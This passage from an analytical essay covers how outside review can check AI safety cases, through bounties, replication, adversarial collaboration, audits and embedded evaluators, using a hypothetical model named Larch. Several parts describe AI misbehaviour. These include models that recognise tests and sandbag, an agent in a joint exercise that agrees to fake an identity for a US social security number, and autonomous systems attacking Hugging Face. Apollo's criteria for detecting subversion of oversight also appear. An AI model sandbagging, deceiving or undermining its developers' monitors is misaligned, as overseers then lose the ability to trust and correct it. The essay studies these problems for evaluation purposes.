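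Fixing flaws is a further bottleneck. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, though not a bounty, shows how fixes can lag when flaws become easier to find. Since April 2026 it has given security researchers access to Anthropic's strongest models to look for vulnerabilities. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers.

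Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its disclosure dashboard, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic, and points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Anthropic's figure is probably the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed. Some of the backlog is also recent. Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between early September and early November, but marked only 15 more as fixed in that time.

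The share of reports that count as correct depends heavily on who judges them. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. curl's maintainers had published 34 of the reports Anthropic sent them. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and hadn't yet assessed the other nine.

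These aren't the same reports, and Anthropic sends many of its findings to maintainers without an outside check. The firms also count a bug as valid if it is real but the maintainer would never bother to fix it. Claude and maintainers also disagree about severity. In an analysis Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

### What would a bounty on a safety case pay for?

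A bounty on Larch's safety case would have to reward reasoning as well as demonstrations. The developer could base the payment on how much an objection changes the case. Pointing out that users can retry would earn a lot, because the low leak rate would no longer be reassuring, while correcting a decimal that doesn't affect the conclusion would earn a token amount. A missing hazard should qualify if the hunter describes a plausible route to harm and says what evidence would show whether the hazard is real, even if they haven't demonstrated the harm.

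A bounty program should also pay some people a fixed fee to read the whole document, as ERROR does, and publish what they checked even if they find nothing. Some of these readers would also need the raw logs.

AI would make it easy to flood such a bounty. If a hundred hunters each ran an AI reviewer that raised seven objections to Larch's case, they could submit 700 objections, most of them minor and many duplicates. The developer could first run several AI reviewers itself, publish a list of their objections with its replies, and pay only for objections that aren't already on that list. A small deposit, refunded for any claim made in good faith, would discourage people from sending objections they haven't read.

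The developer shouldn't be the only judge, because accepting a serious objection would mean paying the bounty hunter and perhaps delaying a release. For minor flaws, curl now makes its judgements in public. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that a maintainer labels each new claim as awaiting assessment, anyone can comment, and the team can reconsider a rejection if someone makes a convincing argument. Developers could handle objections to the logic of a safety case the same way, since most of them reveal nothing dangerous. Readers could then see which objections the developer had rejected and why.

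A working bypass of Larch's filter, or an overlooked route to a weapon, would have to stay private. A small panel with the necessary clearance could judge such findings, under criteria that the developer and outside experts agree on before the bounty opens. In the meantime, hunters could publish a hash of each private claim, as Anthropic does in its ledger for each undisclosed flaw. A hash is a short code computed from the details. It doesn't reveal them, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them. With the hash, hunters could later prove exactly what they had told the developer, and a dated copy would show when.

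## What do replication and reanalysis catch?

Someone who has the logs from Larch's tests, or can run the tests again, can check the developer's numbers in three ways, all of which people often call replication. The simplest is to rerun the original analysis on the original data and see whether it gives the same numbers. A fuller reanalysis uses the same data but makes different choices about how to sort, count and compare them. A replication collects new data. SCORE, a research programme in the social sciences, studied all three under the names reproducibility, robustness and replicability, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

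If an outsider reruns the developer's script on the log of Larch's 2,000 requests, the script will report 12 leaks again, because it still counts every crash as a block. The rerun shows little more than that nobody invented or mistyped the number. An outsider who writes a new script from the description in the safety case has a good chance of finding 32 leaks.

A reanalysis can also expose faulty reasoning. Suppose the 2,000 requests were 100 questions phrased in 20 ways each, and the 12 useful answers were to 12 different questions. The leak rate is still 0.6% per request, but someone who tried every phrasing would get useful answers to 12% of the questions. The developer already had this evidence about retries but had not grouped the results by question.

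A second team could replicate the test by writing 2,000 new requests. If it also sticks to blunt questions in English, it will learn whether the developer was lucky, since 12 leaks are consistent with a true rate of about 0.3% to just over 1%. It would have to ask other kinds of questions to learn whether blunt ones were a fair test.

| Error in Larch's case | Rerun | Reanalysis | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
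| Crashes counted as blocks | Yes, with new code | Yes | Yes, with new code |
| Retries ignored | No | Yes, if the data group requests by question | Yes, if the testers retry |
| Some people's access overlooked | No | No | No |
| Only blunt requests in English | No | No | Yes, with different requests |
| Two worse results left out | No | Yes, if the data include them | Perhaps, if the new leak rate is much higher |
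| Filter loosened since the test | No | No | Yes |

### What raw data reveal

The *BMJ*'s reviewers, who found about 30% of the major errors planted in papers, saw only the manuscripts. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, also asked for individual patients' records. Among more than 500 randomised trials submitted to the journal, Carlisle judged that 73 (14%) contained false data and that 43 (8%) were "zombie" trials, meaning fatally flawed, according to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*. Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of research, writes in *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science* (2024) that Carlisle demanded the raw data for many of the trials and judged 30–40% of those to be zombies, several times the rate for all the trials together.

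Access to raw data probably explains much of the difference. If someone pastes the same block of patients into a spreadsheet twice, the averages may look normal, but the repeated rows are obvious. Still, the trials with and without raw data aren't strictly comparable. If Carlisle asked for raw data more often when a paper already looked wrong, those trials would have contained more false data to begin with. But authors who know their data are false have a reason not to send them. A low detection rate among trials without raw data doesn't mean that few of them were false, because Carlisle had much less chance of noticing.

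Asking everyone for data would remove the editor's part in this selection. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes a nine-month period when *Anaesthesia* requested patient data and statistical code for every randomised trial it sent to peer reviewers.

Published tables can reveal some suspicious data. If researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups will differ in traits such as age and weight only by chance, and statisticians know how large those differences should typically be. In 2012 Carlisle reported that the data in one researcher's trials were very unlikely to have come from proper randomisation. An investigation led to 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*.

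The same idea would work on AI tests. If Larch's developer reported 12 leaks in each of four separate sets of 2,000 requests, a reviewer should ask for the logs, because chance alone would produce four identical counts less than one time in 1,000.

False data also affect later work that relies on them. Alfirevic and colleagues screened 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews and thought 95 of the trials too untrustworthy to include. Leaving those out changed 14 of the reviews, six of them in important ways.

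### When a reanalysis reverses the conclusion

Study 329, sponsored by SmithKline Beecham (now GSK), tested the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 young people. The 2001 paper on the trial implied that the drug was safe and effective for children. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft from a summary of the sponsor's final report, with limited input from the named authors.

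In 2015, independent researchers published a reanalysis of the trial. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, they obtained the original case report forms, which record what happened to each patient, for 34% of the participants. They concluded that some harms had the wrong labels, such as "mood lability" for what they considered suicidality. Overall, they concluded that the trial showed neither efficacy nor safety.

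Rerunning the company's calculations would not have revealed this, because the same labels would have produced the same totals. Larch's graders could similarly mark a half-useful answer as a refusal, and a reviewer would have to read the answers to find the mistake.

The correction came 14 years after the original paper, and old trials can stay in the literature long after someone has criticised them. In August 2026, Gong, Zeng and colleagues were still examining how older trials with serious data problems influence estimates of what these drugs do (*Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*).

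A reanalysis can't reveal results that were left out of the data it starts from. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared the antidepressant trial results submitted to the US drug regulator with the published versions. The journals gave a more favourable picture, and their readers never saw some of the results the regulator had. Similarly, an outsider who received only the set of requests with a 0.6% leak rate could check every line and still not learn about the other two sets.

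Ebrahim and colleagues found in 2014 that few reanalyses of clinical trials had been published, but that a sizeable minority of those changed the trial's conclusion. That share probably overstates how often reanalysis would change the conclusion of a randomly chosen trial, because people have most reason to reanalyse a trial they already doubt, and to publish if the answer changes.

A reanalysis can also be as debatable as the original. Wilshire and colleagues reanalysed data from PACE, a trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, using the trial's preliminary analysis plan, and reported null results. In *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, the trial's team replied that Wilshire and colleagues hadn't justified preferring the preliminary scoring method to the one in the final approved plan. The reanalysis also left out one of the trial's four groups.

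According to the team, two treatments still did significantly better than the comparison group until the critics applied a harsh correction for testing several hypotheses. Researchers often make this correction by multiplying each p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the treatment did nothing, by the number of tests. The critics multiplied by five or six, while the team thought two was right. A p-value of 0.02 would become 0.04 after doubling, below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but 0.10 after multiplying by five.

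That is one side's version of the dispute. When several analytic choices are defensible, a reversed result shows only that the conclusion depends on which one the analyst picks. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* describes a sensible procedure. One researcher reanalysed each drug trial, and two others, who had taken no part in the reanalysis, judged whether the conclusion still held. If they thought it had changed, the first researcher received the trial's statistical plan and listed the differences in method. This helps separate a mistake in the original from a difference in approach.

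### How often published findings hold up

SCORE involved 865 researchers and nearly 3,900 articles, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). The part on replication, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covers 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications produced a significant result in the same direction for 151 findings (55%). With each paper counted once, the figure was 49%, and about 10% of papers had a significant result in the opposite direction. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

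Most of the new studies were easily large enough to detect an effect of the original size, so chance explains few of the failures. But there is no single definition of success, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 measures. The highest figure comes from pooling the new data with the original data, which already favoured the claim. The measure that gave the lowest figure can count a replication as a failure because its effect is larger than the original.

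Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same study. Someone repeating a 2009 experiment that used President Obama as an example could use Obama again or switch to the current president. Similarly, someone repeating a 2025 safety test might have to choose between the original model and its successor.

The SCORE replications covered only positive findings, and some of those would have shrunk anyway because researchers tend to publish results that chance has exaggerated. The replications therefore don't show that about half of AI safety claims are false. The shrinkage is most relevant to a developer's positive claims, such as how much a new filter reduces leaks. Many safety claims instead rest on a null result, where the danger is that the study was too small to detect an effect.

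Larch's novice study had only 20 people in each group. If Larch raised people's scores by half a standard deviation, which is a moderate benefit, a study of that size would fail to find a significant difference about two times in three. A second study of the same size would probably miss the benefit too, and the developer could then say the result had replicated. With 85 people in each group, the chance of missing it would fall to about one in ten.

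### Different teams testing the same AI models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model seemed seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse than OpenAI's o3 was. OpenAI (2025) wrote that its reasoning models, such as o3, had also been robust in its own tests. Neither company repeated the other's tests, so this was closer to a second opinion than a replication. Agreement between different tests is still useful, because they are less likely to share a bug.

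OpenAI also found a problem with its scoring during the exercise. One test used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and an automated grader scored the answers. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one case, a landlord asked what to tell prospective tenants to keep out families and disabled people. Opus 4 answered with lawful screening criteria and a reminder of fair housing law, and the grader counted that as a failure. I find this correction fairly credible because OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from improving a competitor's score.

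Other choices affected the comparison too. OpenAI's red-teamers had developed some of the hardest conversations by attacking OpenAI's models, which probably gave Claude an advantage. In another test, the model had to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer. GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75 when its instructions came in a developer message, a channel meant for businesses that build on the model. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left that channel out of the comparison, and GPT-4.1 scored lower there. Leaving it out made the test fairer but less like the products people use.

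Government institutes have run more controlled comparisons. In late 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same school maths test to Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that all three asked for step-by-step reasoning and supplied eight worked examples, yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points. After sharing code and reading transcripts, the institutes traced the gap to limits on response length and to the code that picked out the final answer. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, so the test had caused more than 60% of the errors it had counted against the model. In a test for a dangerous ability, the same faults would have made the model look safer than it was.

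The institutes also tried different prompts on a reading test. The model scored 73.3 with the British institute's basic instructions and 82.7 with the US institute's more detailed ones, which also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The institutes were measuring different things, and none had made a mistake. The first score shows what the model does with little help, while the second is closer to the most it can do.

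Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a later exercise on whether results change with the language of the test. In July 2025 the institutes tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that two agents were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks included requests to commit fraud and instructions hidden in files. People and two AI judges then decided whether each agent had behaved safely.

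UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* compared two AI judges with people. One judge disagreed with them on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%, with averages of about 23% and 28%. The AI judges were usually too lenient, and in one task they treated moving money out of stolen accounts as a harmless request. If some errors are too strict and others too lenient, they partly offset each other and the overall score changes by less than these percentages, but a safety case may depend on judging a few serious failures correctly. People also sometimes disagreed with each other about whether an agent had done any harm, so their judgments weren't a perfect standard.

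In a separate set of hacking tasks, changing the agents' instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. This is only mildly reassuring, because the institutes tested only two models, made few changes and had limited statistical power. Luck mattered a lot, since on the easier set of 79 tasks, one model solved 49% on some attempts but not others, and the other model 57%. Faults in the test computers also interfered with 13–40% of the tasks the agents failed.

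One of the two models did worse at higher temperature settings, which make responses more random. But the institutes name one model in their summary and the other in their full report. Readers can find that mistake by comparing the two documents, without rerunning anything.

### Why AI tests are hard to repeat

An AI model may be out of date before anyone has finished checking it, whereas paroxetine is the same drug it was in 2001. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published its half of the exchange with Anthropic. A developer can also withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, and outsiders can then reanalyse old results but can't collect new ones. Anyone with a copy of Llama 3.1 405B can still repeat the 2024 maths test. The later test of agents is harder to repeat because Seah and colleagues don't name the models.

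Confidential tests are another obstacle to replication. Outsiders can't use a developer's private questions without negotiating access, but if the developer publishes them, later models may train on them and score better than they would on unseen questions. In July 2026, Canada's AI safety institute argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive test sets, such as those on biological weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

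Larch's developer could follow this advice by publishing the topics, the languages, the number of phrasings per question and the scoring rules, but not the 2,000 requests. Another team could then write its own requests to the same specification. If the two leak rates differed a lot, somebody with access to both sets of requests would have to find out why.

The same month, the network of government institutes now called NAAIMES released its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide recommends scoring every model the same way, but allows prompts to vary when the aim is to find the most a model can do. Evaluators should record each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect. The guide also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires reproducible evaluations. But the guide doesn't cover tests of safeguards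 or studies of how much a model helps people, the two kinds of test in Larch's case.

A model that recognises tests is a harder problem for replication, because it may behave the same way each time a test is repeated. Ten laboratories could get matching results from ten tests that all look artificial. If the model is sandbagging, a faithful replication will reproduce the low score.

The error can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In the joint exercise, an agent agreed to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It may have complied only because it thought the task was fake, in which case the test overstated the danger.

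Replication can help with this if the new test looks less artificial than the old one. Larch's second team could place its dangerous requests in the middle of long, ordinary conversations about biology homework, and send the same requests on their own for comparison. If the two leak rates differed, the developer could no longer assume that 0.6% applies to real use. The difference wouldn't prove that Larch had recognised the test, because a filter may also miss a request more easily in a long conversation.

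## Can opponents settle a dispute by designing the test together?

When a replication fails, the original researchers can reply that the second team ran the wrong test. The PACE team and its critics were still arguing about scoring rules after the results were out, when each side knew which rules helped it. An adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this by having the opponents agree on the test, and on what each possible result would mean, before either sees the data.

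### The procedure

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out a protocol for adversarial collaboration after trying it on a dispute between Hertwig and Kahneman. People read that Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many then judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda fitted a stereotype. Hertwig thought some of them misread the word "and", since "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group.

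The main steps of the protocol are:

1. Choose an arbiter whom both sides trust to referee disagreements, collect the data and keep control of them.
2. Agree on a first study. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least partly, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records the answers.
3. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
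4. Publish together, with separate discussions of a fixed length if the disagreement remains. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other.
5. Set deadlines, because delay breeds discord.

Mellers was the arbiter. Different groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description. They also judged an unrelated "filler" category, high school teachers. Hertwig expected the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the error, but the average estimate for it was still higher than for bank tellers, 40.2 against 24.6.

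Hertwig then proposed dropping the filler, and the error disappeared with the clearer phrase (21.8 against 21.4) but not with plain "and". This surprised Kahneman, who proposed using five fillers, and the error came back (22.8 against 14.3). Both men kept their theories but accepted limits to them. They had also found that a seemingly minor feature of the test could determine the result. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study, with mixed results, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*.

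Mellers and colleagues believed that their method was new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Latham, Erez and Locke had already done something similar.

### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and Deaton reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. Kahneman, but not Deaton, then worked on the contradiction with Killingsworth, and Mellers facilitated.

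Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, assumed that both findings were valid and asked how that could be. They guessed that above some threshold, extra money stops helping an unhappy minority but keeps helping everyone else. To test this, they reanalysed Killingsworth's data on 33,391 employed Americans, who had reported their mood by smartphone. Near the bottom of the happiness range, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 (the old threshold, adjusted for inflation) and then levelled off. In the middle it rose steadily, and near the top it rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

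Each original study had missed something. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had smiled a lot the day before, and high earners averaged 89% of the maximum score. Such questions can separate the unhappy from everyone else, but not the fairly happy from the very happy. Killingsworth had looked only at average happiness for each income, so gains among happier people hid the flattening among the least happy.

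Opponents can still agree on something wrong. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the collaborators took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it, and their model allowed happiness to jump at that point. Without those assumptions, Arslan found only weak evidence of flattening. Any flattening may start above $200,000, where there are few data. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, also puts the plateau around $200,000.

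The collaborators found that each of them had been partly right, so neither had much reason to attack the result. A developer and a critic who reach a compromise could have the same problem, so a third party should check their analysis too.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium ran a much larger collaboration on two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself and is located mainly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, it arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

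*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which supporters of both theories agreed in advance on predictions and on criteria for passing or failing. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people who looked at faces, objects and symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

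The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Many prefrontal electrodes recorded the first burst, but in the main analysis none of the 655 recorded both. The same analysis found both bursts in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so it could detect the predicted pattern.

Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the picture, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. This failure is somewhat weaker evidence against the theory, because only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas involved. The theory did pass the agreed test of whether activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the picture is shown.

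Neither side conceded. The consortium declined to give a verdict, and each side wrote its own interpretation. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of the workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen this possibility. They could test where in the brain each theory places consciousness, but not the mathematical or computational idea at its core, so a supporter could revise the location and keep the idea. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* likewise calls the tested predictions "quite peripheral".

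*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests, in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include supporters of both theories.

Clear conversions seem to be uncommon in adversarial collaborations. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. All the projects had been published or were close to it, so these figures leave out anyone who gave up or fell out.

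### A disagreement about AI risk

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used adversarial collaboration to examine whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records on general questions, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

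The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These changes overstate how far the participants persuaded each other, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention AI risk began to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

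The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of these questions had to be answerable by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such a demonstration.

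Otherwise, the two groups had mostly different cruxes. The sceptics' strongest were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways, while the concerned group's were about progress in alignment research. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

Even a useful crux can leave most of a disagreement in place. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to the METR question would narrow the gap between one typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average. Much of the dispute is about events after 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups' estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

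These forecasts are more than three years old, and both groups may have changed their views. But a safety claim that depends on what much more capable models will eventually do would probably face the same difficulty.

### Real opponents and devil's advocates

A developer that can't find a willing opponent could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. OpenAI's dissent reports are similar, since a staff member has to write one whether or not they doubt the case. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. But Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that sincere dissenters stimulated more and better solutions in a group than people told to play the part. Neither study measured how many errors people find in a technical argument.

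A real opponent also has more reason to keep looking for a better test. When the first experiment favored Kahneman, Hertwig proposed dropping the filler because it seemed to distort the estimates. Someone assigned to argue Hertwig's side might have stopped there. A developer that has to appoint a critic should therefore choose the employee with the most serious doubts.

### When the method suits a safety claim

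Developers and critics do not seem to have published a full adversarial collaboration on a specific safety claim. METR's exchanges with Anthropic come close, but METR was mostly reviewing evidence that Anthropic had already gathered.

The method suits disputes about something both sides can observe before the decision is due. It works well for testing whether people can get past Larch's filter by retrying, because the test would take a few weeks. It is a poor way to settle whether a later model would hide dangerous goals, because either side could explain away almost any result, as the consciousness theorists did.

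Both sides need the same evidence when they design the test. If Larch's developer knows about the two unpublished sets of requests with higher leak rates and the critic doesn't, the developer can negotiate for a test that uses the kind of request the filter handles well.

Negotiations can also take too long. Isch and colleagues found that most participants considered these projects harder than ordinary ones, partly because opponents discussed every choice of method at length. AI may save some of that time. *AI Assists Adversarial Collaboration in Debate on Minority Salience* describes a dispute about visual perception in which language models organised the arguments and suggested experiments.

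### What Larch's developer and critic would write down

Suppose a critic says that the 0.6% leak rate is meaningless because users can retry. The developer replies that someone whose first attempts fail will mostly keep failing, because the filter catches similar phrasings. The two agree to give 100 people without scientific training 100 attempts each at getting dangerous answers from the app version due for release. Participants may rephrase, switch languages and upload files. They see only whether Larch answered, and specialists with clearance judge whether the answer was useful.

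| | Developer | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | About 5 of the 100 people get a useful answer | About 45 do, as they would if attempts were independent |
| Result that would change their mind | 30 or more | 10 or fewer |
| What they would then do | Withdraw the first step of the safety case and postpone the release | Withdraw the objection about retries |
| Excuse they give up in advance | The participants were unusually persistent | Real attackers would have more time |

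If the true rate is 5%, there is about a 99% chance that ten or fewer people will succeed. If it is 45%, there is a more than 99% chance that 30 or more will. A result of 11 to 29 successes would leave the dispute open, and each side could then propose one more test, to be finished before the release date.

The document should also cover details that people would otherwise argue about later. For example, any answer that gets through because the filter crashed counts as a leak, the arbiter keeps the logs, and the result no longer applies if the developer changes the filter before release.

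Both sides should also write down what the test can't settle. Even if only five people succeed, as the developer predicts, that is far more than 1 in 1,000. The safety claim would then depend almost entirely on the second step of Larch's case, that a useful answer doesn't help a novice much. The evidence for that step is a one-day study with twenty people in each group.

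## Who should choose and pay the reviewers, and what must they be allowed to see and publish?

Both sides of an adversarial collaboration have to trust the arbiter. In most reviews of safety claims, however, the developer alone picks the reviewer, decides what the reviewer may see and sometimes pays the reviewer. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their pollution auditors similarly until a field experiment measured the auditors' honesty.

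### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat required factories in certain polluting industries to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. The other had a new one for two years, with four changes:

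- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technicians went back to a random sample of the factories and measured again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with those second measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was too high. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut the most.

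Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a few dishonest firms can't explain the old system's false reports. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer, and the new rules removed that risk.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the factories in the second group got randomly assigned auditors, pooled payment and repeat measurements all at once. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, but by then the auditors had had a year to learn that someone was checking their work. Paying AI assessors from a common fund might achieve little if developers could still choose them, or if nobody checked their findings.

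A technician can measure a chimney again within weeks, while a second review of an AI safety case could take months. But a regulator wouldn't have to repeat every review. If it repeated one in five at random, an assessor who went easy on five developers would have a 67% chance of having at least one of those reviews repeated. The regulator could also occasionally give assessors a safety case with planted errors, as researchers have done with journal reviewers.

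Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could penalise factories, which is probably why honest readings led to cleaner air. An honest report on an AI model will not make the model safer if the developer is free to ignore it.

### The September pledges

AI developers offered outsiders more access after an accident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of frontier AI companies called for pacing frontier AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. These evaluators, whom OpenAI calls embedded assessors, are outsiders who work inside a developer with some of the access its staff have.

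Anthropic, and then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 12, promised independent evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team was starting to get this access. OpenAI named its first assessors on November 16, but they will have much less access.

Taken literally, employee-like access would let reviewers do what a new researcher at an AI company usually can: read the internal chat, look through old experiments and ask colleagues why a test was dropped. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors at OpenAI could see the company's internal Slack and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Transluce, one of the four, writes that its access is "not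 comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI presented the November programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers that plausible but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement left out. If both judgements are right, the Accord commits developers to some form of outside assessment, but not to employee-like access. The Accord also seems to lack legal force, since Mowshowitz says nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this.

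OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Starting small is reasonable for a pilot, but Altman had promised more than a pilot, and there is no public date for delivering the rest.

### What the four assessors will examine

The four organisations have different jobs. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample the model at different stages of training. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the monitors.

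Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, as well as the models' raw chains of thought, many transcripts from past training and tests, and safety case documents. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right.

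Apollo's job is the closest to reviewing a safety case. It is to test four claims about subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make all four with confidence in order to continue safely:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
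2. Strong tests and red-teaming find no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the developer was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, somebody would notice.

The second and third claims depend on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace, a careful saboteur would also produce a year of clean logs. The first claim needs different evidence, because even a model that has never misbehaved may have earned rewards in training for getting around a restriction.

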